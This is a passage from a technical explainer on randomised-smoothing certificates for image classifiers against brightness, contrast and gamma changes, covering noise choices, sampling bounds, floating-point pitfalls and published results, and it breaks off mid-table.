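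Uniform noise cannot certify a shift of more than half the width of its interval, because most draws would then land where the defender drew nothing before, and the original vote provides no information about them. Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails, does best of the two-sided options at high confidence. An attack of a given size can multiply the probability of a Laplace draw by at most a fixed factor, so the 0.1% of wrong answers can grow by no more than that factor. With normal noise, the factor has no upper limit.

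The exponential distribution produces only positive numbers, many of them small and a few large. If the attacker can only increase the parameter, the proof only has to cover shifts of this distribution to the right. At p_A = 0.9, exponential noise certifies a shift of 1.61 to the right but only 0.59 to the left, because a shift to the left produces negative values that the defender never drew. Exponential noise therefore suits parameters that cannot be negative, such as the squared radius of a Gaussian blur.

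That advantage depends partly on how one compares the distributions, though. Li and colleagues assume that f is equally confident under any two noises with the same variance. An exponential distribution is the right half of a Laplace distribution with the same scale, and the two have the same limit. The exponential looks better in the table only because its variance is half as large at that scale. Its draws are typically just as far from "no change" as the Laplace draws, so a network that is less confident under large changes may not be any more confident under exponential noise.

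The experiments do not settle this point. Li and colleagues compared noise distributions only for blur, using exponential, uniform and folded normal noise with equal variance. Exponential noise gave the largest average certified range on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but none of the three distributions was two-sided.

For brightness, which an attacker can raise or lower, they used normal noise. *General Lipschitz* (2023), a later method for resolvable transformations, also draws additive parameters from a normal distribution. By the formulas, when the certified range is about as large as the standard deviation, the winning class would need 79% of the votes with uniform noise and 84% with normal noise. This doesn't establish that a network trained on uniform noise would certify more pictures.

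### Training the base classifier

Smoothing doesn't help if the network mislabels most of the shifted copies. Certifying shifts of up to 0.4 with σ = 0.4 requires f to return the right label on more than 84.1% of the draws. About 32% of all draws lie beyond ±0.4, so f must also label many pictures correctly outside the certified range.

Li and colleagues therefore trained f on randomly changed pictures, usually drawing the parameter from the same distribution that they later used for smoothing. They added a consistency loss, which penalises the network when its predictions differ between random versions of the same picture. This raises p_A by encouraging agreement between versions, whereas ordinary training rewards a correct label on each version separately.

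On MNIST they trained a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers for 100 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, for 150 passes. For ImageNet they trained an existing ResNet-50 for only two more passes, so adapting a network to brightness does not always require training it from scratch.

The clearest evidence that this training matters comes from a harder test that combines blur, translation, brightness and contrast. Li and colleagues correctly certified 58.2% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on ImageNet with the training, but none on either dataset when they smoothed ordinary networks without it. The test does not isolate brightness, or separate the effect of the consistency loss from that of the random changes.

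The proof does not depend on f's training, so bad training reduces accuracy or certified range but never makes a certificate false. A better network can also replace f without a new proof. Li and colleagues did not tune their training settings and expected better training to improve their results.

### The certified results

Li and colleagues used the same 500 test images per dataset as in their attacks on undefended networks. They classified 100,000 randomly changed copies of each image, with α = 0.001. They believed they were the first to certify robustness to brightness changes alone. In the table, "ordinary" means the undefended networks, which have the same design.

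| Data | Brightness range | Ordinary network, clean | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, under adaptive attack | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet | ±40% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Certified accuracy is slightly lower than the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on ImageNet. Certifying one image took an average of 2.1, 4.4 and 45.1 seconds respectively on a single graphics card.

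The certified accuracy is also close to the accuracy under attack. One adaptive attack tried 100 shifts per picture, favouring those near the ends of the range, where a failure seemed most likely. The other started from a shift drawn in the same way and took ten steps, each time changing the shift in whichever direction raised the network's loss more. Neither attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two pictures from the clean result, and on every dataset the certified accuracy was at most two pictures below the accuracy under these attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain random shifts did slightly more damage than the adaptive attacks, leaving 87.2%, one picture above the certified figure.

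The ImageNet result hardly depends on the exact amount of noise. Li and colleagues trained and smoothed with three values of σ and certified the same range of ±40% each time:

| σ | p_A needed for a shift of 0.4 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.909 | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.841 | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.788 | 69.4% | 67.6% |

More noise lowers the vote share that a certificate requires, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4 the two effects nearly cancel, and certified accuracy differs by one picture out of 500. At σ = 0.5 the second effect is larger, and certified accuracy falls.

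Certificates can also hold beyond the stated range. Li and colleagues report that extending the ImageNet range from ±40% to ±50% lowers certified accuracy only from 70.4% to 70.0%. (Their main table gives 70.0% for ±40%, so one of these figures is slightly off.) At σ = 0.4, the wider range raises the required p_A from 0.841 to 0.894. Most correctly classified pictures evidently meet both thresholds, as expected if f gives the same answer for nearly all random shifts.

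A network trained for certification can do worse than an ordinary one on other kinds of brightening. Li and colleagues tested their networks for combined changes on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, public collections of artificially corrupted pictures. At the highest brightness setting, these networks scored 71.8% and 35.8%, while ordinary networks scored 82.4% and 56.8%. They suggest that the pictures were too badly damaged, since even people could hardly tell them apart. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary network still labelled more than half of the ImageNet-C pictures correctly.

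Part of the gap was already present on clean images, where the networks trained for combined changes had an accuracy of only 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 61.6% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they lost 5.8 points to the corruption, slightly less than the ordinary network's 6.2. On ImageNet they lost 25.8 points and the ordinary network lost 17.6, so the training seems to have made severe brightening harder to handle there. This comparison did not include the networks trained for brightness alone, which produced the 87.0% and 70.0% figures.

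## Estimating the guarantee from samples

The brightness certificate depends on p_A, the probability that the base classifier f returns the leading label when the defender draws the shift at random. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural network, which Cohen and colleagues call the one major drawback of randomised smoothing. The defender has to estimate it by sampling shifts and counting the labels f returns. If the estimate is too high, the certificate could cover shifts that change the label.

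### From votes to a range

Cohen and colleagues introduced the standard procedure, which *Robust and Accurate* (2022) restates compactly. For brightness it goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of random shifts, run f on the shifted copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger batch of n shifts and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which may exceed the true p_A with probability at most α.
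4. If the bound is not above one half, abstain, which means returning neither a label nor a certificate.
5. Otherwise certify all shifts |b| smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(bound).

The fresh batch matters because the label that leads a batch may lead only by chance. If two labels are equally likely, one of them still leads in almost any batch, and a bound computed from those same votes would exceed one half with probability up to 2α instead of α. With a fresh batch, a badly chosen candidate usually results in an abstention.

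Step 3 normally uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For x votes out of n it is

inf{p : P(Bin(n, p) ≥ x) > α},

where Bin(n, p) is the number of votes the candidate gets if each copy independently votes for it with probability p. In words, the bound rules out every p so low that x or more votes would be a one-in-a-thousand event (for α = 0.001). If 900 of 1,000 copies vote "frog", the bound is 0.867. With σ = 0.3 this certifies shifts up to 0.334, whereas taking the 90% at face value would give 0.384. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000 the bound rises to 0.897 and the limit to 0.379.

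The Clopper–Pearson bound has no simple formula, so *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses a normal approximation to work out how the range shrinks with fewer samples. This is useful for planning, but issuing a certificate requires more care. When all copies agree, the sample variance is zero, so a plain normal approximation would put the lower bound at 1 and certify every possible shift.

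Abstentions count as failures in certified accuracy. They are hard to avoid when the vote is close. If the true share is 52%, it typically takes about 6,000 copies for the bound to exceed one half. The threshold of one half comes from the simplification p_B = 1 − p_A. One can instead bound the runner-up's share separately and split α between the two bounds. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with pixel noise on CIFAR-10, and the average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

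### The ceiling set by the number of samples

The best possible result is that the network labels all n copies "frog". If it labels each copy "frog" with probability p, it does so for all n with probability pⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). No network, however good, can get a higher bound from n samples. The table gives this maximum for α = 0.001 and the brightness shifts it allows, in units of the noise's standard deviation σ.

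| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Limit with normal noise | Limit with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.841 | 1.00σ | 0.81σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.42σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 3.03σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 4.66σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 6.28σ |

Nine noisy copies cannot certify an image, because even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.46, below the required 0.5. With normal noise, copies beyond about a thousand increase the certified radius little, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only 1.35σ. The same increase adds more than twice as much with Laplace noise, so its advantage at high confidence only appears with enough samples.

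Li and colleagues used σ = 0.4 to certify brightness changes of ±40% on ImageNet, so the range to be proved was exactly one standard deviation. This requires a vote share of 84.1%, which 40 unanimous copies are enough to establish. They used 100,000. The extra copies matter only for pictures whose vote share is near 84.1%, or for finding how much further the range extends.

The ceiling also makes the Clopper–Pearson bound needlessly cautious for very confident classifiers. If the true p_A is above α^(1/n), the bound can never overstate it, so the error probability is zero even though the defender allowed 0.1%. Voráček says this caution causes the sharp drop at the right-hand end of many published curves of certified accuracy against radius. To remove it, he randomises the bound. The defender draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1, and after a unanimous vote the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n).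 The error probability is then exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other valid bound does better.

I doubt many defenders will want this, even though it raises the limit from 3.81σ to 3.84σ at 100,000 unanimous copies and W = 0.5. When W is below 0.001, the formula sets the bound at 1 and certifies every shift, so one run in a thousand produces an absurd certificate. The defender also has to keep the first draw of W, even if it is disappointing.

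### What α covers

The 0.1% applies to one certificate for one picture. If each of 500 test pictures gets a certificate with α = 0.001 and independent draws, the chance that at least one bound is too high can be as large as 39%. The expected number of such errors is at most 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy, so they have little effect on the benchmark figure. A certificate with an overstated bound can still be correct, because the label may be stable anyway.

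Someone who needs all 500 certificates to hold at once can divide α by 500. With 100,000 unanimous copies, this lowers the limit for normal noise only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ. The choice of α matters more when there are few samples. Muravev and Petiushko, who were limited to fewer draws of gamma in their tests on stored images, found that a larger α raised certified accuracy because the classifier abstained less often, but it also reduced the confidence in each certificate.

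*General Lipschitz* applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the vote, but it also uses sampling and interpolation to approximate the functions that turn the vote share into a range of parameters. The stated confidence, set by α, does not account for errors in this approximation.

A certificate also applies to the exact smoothed classifier g, which cannot be computed. A deployed program estimates g's answer from a finite number of votes on the image it receives, which an attacker may have changed. Near the edge of the certified range, the proof guarantees only that each vote has a slightly better than even chance of going to the leading label. The program may then abstain or, if it takes few votes, return the wrong label, even though the certificate is correct.

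The choice of test pictures adds a different kind of error. With 500 pictures and a certified accuracy near 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), or 2.1 percentage points. *General Lipschitz* lists certified accuracies of 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67 for three methods on ImageNet brightness and marks the highest as the best. On a test set of 500, each difference of 0.01 would correspond to five pictures.

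Comparing the methods on the same pictures helps, because easy and hard pictures then affect all methods equally, but a gap this small could still be due to chance. Suppose one method certifies five pictures that the other misses, and the other certifies none that the first misses. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. In practice, each method usually certifies some pictures that the other misses, which weakens the evidence. This calculation also leaves out the random variation from training the network.

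### Stopping early without cheating

If f gives the same answer on every copy of a picture, 100,000 copies are far more than necessary. Voráček points out that the same is true when a picture can't be certified. If the true vote share is 50% and the certificate needs 60%, a thousand copies are enough to show almost beyond doubt that the share is too low. An obvious way to use fewer copies is to check the votes as they come in and stop once the answer is clear.

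Recomputing the ordinary 0.1% bound after every look at the votes breaks the guarantee. Each look is another chance for the bound to exceed the true p_A by luck, and a program that kept looking indefinitely would be certain to overstate p_A eventually. The defender has to divide the error allowance, α, among all the looks. Horváth and colleagues (2022) allowed four looks, after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies of the image, and gave each a quarter of α.

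Voráček uses confidence sequences, which update the interval as votes arrive and keep the probability that any interval is ever wrong below α. One version computes a new interval only when the number of copies has doubled. The interval after 2^k copies is allowed an error probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, and never add up to more than α, however long sampling continues.

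The other version uses an imaginary bet. For each possible value p of the vote share, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. A winning stake on "frog" pays 1/p times its value, and a winning stake on anything else pays 1/(1 − p) times its value. After H "frog" votes in t copies, the gambler puts a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on "frog" and the rest on anything else. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, so the defender can discard any p for which the gambler reaches 1,000 units. The money is a convex function of p, so the remaining values always form an interval, and a binary search finds its ends.

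For a picture with a unanimous vote and a target of one standard deviation, these formulas give 55 copies with betting, 64 with doubling and 100 with the schedule of Horváth and colleagues. A defender who fixes the number in advance needs 40, so being able to stop at any time takes 15 more copies with betting.

Voráček tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with pixel noise (σ = 1), checking only whether each picture could be certified at a given radius. For these tests, he changed the first version to run its check after every 10% increase in the number of copies instead of every doubling, and adjusted the shares of α to match. The table shows the average number of copies per picture.

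| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| A look after every 10% growth | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All of these are far below 100,000, but the ratios between them are less reliable. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the test at radius 0.5, betting needed 2,206 copies and the older method 4,150, so the saving fell from 73% to 47%. The tests did not include brightness, but the estimation step is the same for any kind of smoothing, and a brightness classifier that nearly always gives the same answer should be especially easy. A picture whose vote share is almost exactly at the threshold can need any number of copies, so a practical program still needs a cap.

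The savings depend on asking a yes-or-no question. To estimate the vote share to within 0.01, the same methods needed an average of about 200,000 copies per picture, and to estimate it to within 0.03 they needed about 21,000. Users who want the largest certifiable range for each picture will not save much.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a small first batch of samples to get a rough interval for p_A, then picks the smallest sample size that keeps the loss of certified range, compared with using the maximum sample size, under a chosen limit. Voráček regards this rule as a heuristic and argues that a confidence sequence can choose the sample size with a guarantee, by stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

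Li and colleagues also stop early, but only for rotation and scaling, where they have to certify every angle or size in a series and can give up on an image at the first failure.

Reusing earlier results can also save computation when a network changes slightly after certification, for example through compression. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) stores the random seeds and the old network's predictions, runs the new network on some of the same noisy copies and bounds the probability ζ that the two disagree. The new network's p_A can be at most ζ lower than the old one's. The method saves samples because the probability of a rare event can be bounded tightly with relatively few of them. A thousand copies without any disagreement are enough to bound ζ at 0.7%, whereas estimating a vote share of 90% to that precision would take about 18,000.

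### When the computer's arithmetic breaks the proof

The theorems assume real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of binary digits. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched the floating-point numbers next to the edge of a certified radius for pictures that lie inside it and still change the label. They found such pictures for more than half of random linear classifiers, for up to 23% of MNIST pictures with a linear support vector machine and up to 15% with a small neural network. These rates apply when ordinary software computes the distance between the pictures. The rates were lower but not zero with a strict upper bound on the true distance.

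Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not always work. The error depends on the data and the model, and attacks can succeed even after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed lower and upper limits through every calculation. However, the certificates they broke were calculated directly from the classifier, not from a vote.

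Rounding errors can make a smoothing certificate false, as *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) demonstrates with a few lines of code. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and some results can arise from one starting value but not from another. A classifier can therefore detect which value the noise was added to. The paper's example classifier takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and returns 1 if the result is unchanged and 0 otherwise. It returned 1 for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies that the prediction stays the same within a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, even though it changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

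For a picture with only one grey pixel, pixel noise and a random brightness shift are the same, so this is also a false brightness certificate. Voráček and Hein then construct a two-class classifier for full CIFAR-10 pictures. It is certified at radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test pictures, although each has a picture with another label within distance 1. They warn that a company could use such a construction to fake good results on a test set it knows.

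Their repair avoids floating-point addition. Stored pictures consist of whole levels from 0 to 255, so the procedure puts a rounding step in front of f and treats it as part of the base classifier. This means f receives only whole levels, which the defender can draw directly. The program calculates the probability of each rounded noise value to as many digits as necessary and uses random 64-bit integers to choose among the values. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized picture, the probability that even one value is wrong is below 0.000004. In the one-number example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, safely below 0.82.

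For ordinary networks, the repair barely changes certified accuracy. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the sound procedure's certified accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the usual one's at every radius and noise level that Voráček and Hein list. False certificates are therefore mainly a worry when the person who supplies the classifier has a reason to cheat. The repair still adds too little time to justify skipping it. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the noise was drawn once and reused for every picture, though it took 31.70 seconds with fresh noise. Reuse leaves each certificate valid, but one unlucky draw can then spoil many certificates at once.

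Voráček and Hein prove their result for pixel noise. It should extend to brightness, where a shift stays uniform after rounding and the defender needs only one whole number per copy. Extending it to contrast and gamma should be harder.

### Bounding the risk from a random change

CC-Cert (Pautov et al., 2022) also uses samples but gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the probability that a transformation parameter drawn at random from a stated distribution changes the label. The method never applies one transformation on top of another, so it does not need a composition rule, and rotation or JPEG compression is no harder in principle than brightness.

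If 1,000 shifts drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 all leave f's answer unchanged, a Clopper–Pearson bound gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.69% of shifts drawn in the same way would change it. The bound assumes that real shifts follow the tested distribution, so it does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who chooses the shift. It can also mislead when there is no attacker. For example, if the failures all lay close together and a badly placed lamp produced only shifts from an interval of width 0.05 around them, f could fail on 11% of the lamp's shifts.

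Smoothing can begin with the same kind of vote. Suppose 1,000 shifts from a normal distribution with σ = 0.4 all produce the answer "frog". The network f may still fail at a shift of 0.2, but the smoothed classifier g returns "frog" for every shift up to 0.98. This guarantee carries a 0.1% risk of error from an unlucky sample and assumes no clipping or rounding. To benefit from it, the defender has to use g in place of f and run the network on many copies of every picture.

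## Gamma and contrast: smoothing over a factor

The brightness proof works because the attacker's shift adds to the defender's. Gamma and contrast factors multiply, so an attack multiplies the defender's random factors by its own. If the defender draws gamma factors between 0.5 and 2 and the attacker has already applied γ = 2, the original image in effect receives factors between 1 and 4.

The defender can smooth over the factor by drawing its logarithm from a normal distribution, or by drawing the factor itself from a distribution over positive numbers. Both methods certify a range of factors around 1. The proofs below assume no rounding or clipping.

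### Normal noise on the logarithm

Since ln(βγ) = ln β + ln γ, the brightness proof carries over with ln γ in place of the shift b. If the defender draws ln β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the certificate is

|ln γ| < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.4 and p_A = 0.9, the limit is 0.513, which covers gamma factors from 0.60 to 1.67. The factors follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed.

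Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the standard deviation of the noise, because noise with standard deviation σ on the base-c logarithm is the same as noise with standard deviation σ·ln c on the natural logarithm. Muravev and Petiushko describe this route as flexible because the defender can choose both the base and the standard deviation, but choosing the base adds no flexibility beyond choosing σ.

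### Rayleigh noise on the factor

Muravev and Petiushko's own proposal is to draw the factor directly. Exponential noise would also be positive, but its most likely value is 0, and a gamma factor of 0 turns every non-black pixel white. They wanted draws concentrated around 1 and chose the Rayleigh distribution, which has the density

p(z) = (z/s²)·e^(−z²/(2s²)) for z ≥ 0,

where s sets the scale. With s = 1/√(2 ln 2), or about 0.849, half of the draws fall below 1 and half above. The probability of drawing a factor of at most z is then F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²).

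The proof follows the same path as the one for brightness. After an attack γ, the total change to the original picture is βγ, which has a Rayleigh distribution with scale γs instead of s. Dividing the new density by the old one gives the likelihood ratio

Λ(z) = γ⁻² · exp((z²/(2s²)) · (1 − 1/γ²)).

As z increases, this ratio always rises if γ > 1 and always falls if γ < 1. This property, called a monotone likelihood ratio, makes the worst classifier easy to find.

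Take γ > 1 first. The attack makes small total factors rarer, so the worst classifier returns the leading label for all factors up to some cut-off t and another label beyond it. The cut-off satisfies F(t) = p_A, which means 2^(−t²) = 1 − p_A. After the attack, the total factor stays below t only if the defender draws less than t/γ. The leading label's share is therefore at least

1 − 2^(−t²/γ²) = 1 − (1 − p_A)^(1/γ²).

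A runner-up gains most by occupying the largest factors, where the attack raises its share from p_B to p_B^(1/γ²). The leading label wins as long as

1 − (1 − p_A)^(1/γ²) > p_B^(1/γ²).

As γ grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the condition holds up to one limit, γ₂, and fails from there on.

For γ < 1, the worst classifier instead returns the leading label for the largest factors and the runner-up for the smallest. After the attack, the leading label's share is p_A^(1/γ²) and the runner-up's is 1 − (1 − p_B)^(1/γ²). The leading label wins for all γ above a single limit, γ₁.

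With the usual simplification p_B = 1 − p_A, both conditions say that the leading label must keep more than half of the votes, and taking logarithms gives the limits directly:

γ₁ = √(ln p_A / ln ½), γ₂ = √(ln(1 − p_A) / ln ½).

For p_A = 0.9, the certified range of γ is 0.39 to 1.82. The label keeps at least 66% of the votes at γ = 0.5 and at least 64% at γ = 1.5. Bounding the runner-up's probability, p_B, separately can widen the range a lot when confidence is low. For p_A = 0.6, Muravev and Petiushko's table gives a range of 0.86 to 1.15 when p_B = 0.4, but 0.71 to 1.33 when p_B = 0.2.

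They derive the same range in two other ways, one using Li and colleagues' general theorem. The derivations agree because, as with brightness, no formula that uses only these vote shares can certify a wider range.

The upper limit is hard to extend because the permitted error rate falls rapidly as γ grows. A factor γ above 1 can be certified only if f is wrong on fewer than one draw in 2^(γ²), which is one in 16 for γ = 2, one in 512 for γ = 3 and one in 65,536 for γ = 4.

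### A noise whose spread is fixed

The formulas for γ₁ and γ₂ would not contain the scale s even if the median had not been set to 1. Each limit is a ratio of two quantiles of the same distribution, and both quantiles are proportional to s, so s cancels. A larger s multiplies every draw by a constant, as if the defender applied a fixed gamma correction to each copy and then drew from the original distribution.

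The choice of s still affects how well f recognises the copies. Muravev and Petiushko, using a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, got better certificates with a median of 1 than with a mean of 1. Setting the mean to 1 moves the median to 0.94, which makes the typical copy slightly brighter than the original.

The defender can't adjust the spread through s, because the logarithm of a Rayleigh draw has a standard deviation of π/(2√6), or 0.641, whatever the value of s. With normal noise, a defender who needs only a narrow range can lower σ and apply milder changes to the inputs of f. Muravev and Petiushko suggest further research into a family of distributions with adjustable variance.

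One such family, the Weibull distributions, follows easily from the Rayleigh result. If the defender raises each Rayleigh draw to a power c, the spread of its logarithm becomes 0.641·c and the certified range becomes γ₁^c to γ₂^c. For p_A = 0.9 and c = ½, the range narrows to 0.62–1.35, but the copies are changed much less.

On a logarithmic scale, Rayleigh smoothing is additive smoothing with skewed noise. The sampled factor is below ¼ in 4.2% of cases but above 4 in only 0.0015%. The method therefore needs no separate theory of multiplication, and its novelty is the shape of the noise.

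With pixel noise, the shape of the noise distribution might hardly have mattered. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) varied the exponent in the formula for normal noise and found that the certified ℓ2 radius stayed almost the same. On an image with 150,000 values, the length of the noise vector barely varies. For normal noise, the squared length is within 1% of its average more than 99% of the time, and other exponents give similar results.

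This averaging does not happen with a single factor. In one dimension, an exponent of 1 gives Laplace noise, an exponent of 2 gives normal noise, and the noise approaches uniform as the exponent grows. As with brightness, the limits for these three distributions differ widely at high confidence.

### Where the skew helps

The next table lists the gamma factors that each of the other distributions can certify when ln γ has the same spread as under Rayleigh noise (0.641).

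| p_A | Rayleigh | Normal on ln γ | Laplace on ln γ | Uniform on ln γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86–1.15 | 0.85–1.18 | 0.90–1.11 | 0.80–1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.39–1.82 | 0.44–2.27 | 0.48–2.07 | 0.41–2.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.12–2.58 | 0.22–4.45 | 0.17–5.89 | 0.34–2.97 |
| 0.999 | 0.04–3.16 | 0.14–7.26 | 0.06–16.7 | 0.33–3.03 |

When p_A is at least 0.9, Rayleigh noise gives the certified range that extends furthest below 1, but that range extends less far above 1. It extends further below 1 than the range for normal noise only when p_A exceeds about 0.72.

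The two sides differ because of the likelihood ratio. For γ < 1, the ratio is largest at z = 0, where it equals 1/γ². An attack with γ = 0.2 can therefore multiply the share of wrong answers by at most 25, so a very confident classifier can still give the correct answer in the majority of cases. For γ > 1, the ratio has no upper limit, so even very rare wrong answers among the largest factors can grow to a majority.

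These comparisons hold p_A fixed, but a real network's p_A varies with the kind of noise. Suppose f labels a picture correctly for all gamma factors up to 3 and wrongly for all larger ones. Normal noise with the same spread gives a factor above 3 in 4.3% of draws, so p_A is 95.7% and the certified range is 0.33 to 3. Rayleigh noise gives a factor above 3 in only 0.2% of draws, so p_A is 99.8% and the certified range is 0.053 to 3. Both ranges reach the true breaking point at 3, but the Rayleigh range now extends much further below 1.

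If f instead failed only for factors below ⅓, normal noise would again certify factors from 0.33 to 3, while Rayleigh noise would certify only 0.33 to 1.94. Which noise is better depends on which factors make the network fail, and for gamma correction there is some reason to expect it to fail at large factors.

### Large factors push pictures towards black

On the logarithmic scale, γ = 10 and γ = 0.1 are equally far from 1, but they do different amounts of damage. In Muravev and Petiushko's example, γ = 10 changes a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.00098, which is almost exactly black, while γ = 0.1 changes it to 0.933, which is not as close to white.

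The corrected pixel equals e^(−γ·ln(1/x)), so its distance from black shrinks exponentially as γ grows. As γ approaches 0, its distance from white is roughly γ·ln(1/x), which shrinks only in proportion to γ.

A classifier depends on different pixels staying distinguishable. Pixels of 0.3 and 0.6 differ by 0.064 after γ = 0.1, or about 16 levels of an 8-bit file. After γ = 10 they differ by 0.006, or about one and a half levels. Large factors thus move different pictures towards the same black image, and Muravev and Petiushko say this makes the base classifier err more often. In a picture made up almost entirely of near-white pixels, however, darkening spreads the values apart and small factors merge them.

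Rayleigh noise suits this asymmetry, because it spends most of its extreme draws on small factors, which the network tolerates better.

### Five kinds of noise on CIFAR-10

In the conference version of their paper, Muravev and Petiushko compared Rayleigh noise with uniform, normal and Laplace noise. They trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 following Li and colleagues' procedure, including the consistency loss, and certified 500 test images using 100,000 copies of each and α = 0.001. For small gamma factors, Rayleigh smoothing had the highest certified accuracy of the four.

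An earlier round of tests with ResNet-20, a smaller network, gave similar results. Rayleigh smoothing beat normal smoothing for factors near 0.2, and none of the tested settings for normal noise was better across all factors. At the same spread, certifying γ = 0.2 requires a p_A of 97.3% with Rayleigh noise and 99.4% with normal noise, so the formulas alone predict some advantage for Rayleigh noise.

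For γ above 1, the alternatives do much better under the formulas. With Rayleigh noise, certifying γ = 5 would require the classifier to give fewer than one wrong answer in 2²⁵ draws. Establishing so low an error rate would take about 230 million copies, even if none were misclassified. Muravev and Petiushko therefore claim only that no other distribution consistently outperforms theirs.

They also tried the inverse Rayleigh distribution, which replaces each draw β by 1/β. The endpoints of the certified range are then replaced by their reciprocals, so at p_A = 0.9 it covers factors from 0.55 to 2.56 instead of 0.39 to 1.82. As expected, inverse Rayleigh smoothing gave better certificates for large factors than ordinary Rayleigh smoothing did, but they were worse than the ordinary Rayleigh certificates for the corresponding small factors.

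This is the best evidence that gamma correction itself is lopsided. The two formulas are exact mirror images, so the two accuracy curves would be too if the networks handled brightening and darkening equally well. The difference between the curves must come from the networks, either from the images they were given or from what each learned in training.

### Results without rounding

Muravev and Petiushko believe that theirs are the first certificates against gamma correction. These are their headline results for exact pixel values, with 1,000 copies per picture and α = 0.001:

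| Data | Base network | Gamma range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.154 to 2.44 | 81% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.100 to 2.68 | 63% |

The ranges are wide. The ImageNet range turns a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 into anything from 0.93 to 0.16.

The end points are odd because Muravev and Petiushko chose ranges that Rayleigh smoothing could itself produce as certificates. A unanimous vote over 1,000 copies gives a lower bound of 0.9931 on p_A, which the formulas turn into a range of 0.100 to 2.68. The ImageNet range is therefore the widest that 1,000 copies can certify. A single dissenting vote raises the lower end to about 0.115, so the image is no longer certified over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 range corresponds to 995 votes out of 1,000.

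The 63% can thus be read as the share of ImageNet pictures that f labelled correctly under all 1,000 random gamma corrections. On average, about seven of these gamma values fall below 0.1 and another seven above 2.68, so f had to be right on some very washed-out and very dark copies. More copies would probably have certified a wider range for many of these pictures, but the figure doesn't show how much wider.

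Choosing a range whose two ends require the same p_A under the Rayleigh formula also makes the method look better. For the round range from 0.5 to 2, Rayleigh noise needs a p_A of 93.75%, set by the upper end, while normal noise with the same spread needs only 86%. For the ImageNet range, Rayleigh noise needs the lower p_A. Normal noise with the same spread would need 99.98%, which takes about 42,000 unanimous copies. A defender could certify down to γ = 0.1 with 1,000 copies by raising σ to 0.94, but then about 7% of the draws would exceed γ = 4.

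Muravev and Petiushko compared the smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture trained on gamma-corrected pictures but not smoothed. They found the two almost equally robust over a series of gamma factors. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the training, and that smoothing provides the proof but requires running the network many times per picture.

### A lower figure in a later comparison

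The 2024 version of *General Lipschitz*, whose certificates are numerical approximations, compares its method with Rayleigh smoothing on ImageNet. Its figures for Rayleigh smoothing are well below the original 63%, even though the ranges are much narrower.

| Gamma range on ImageNet | Rayleigh smoothing, original paper | Rayleigh smoothing, re-run | *General Lipschitz* |
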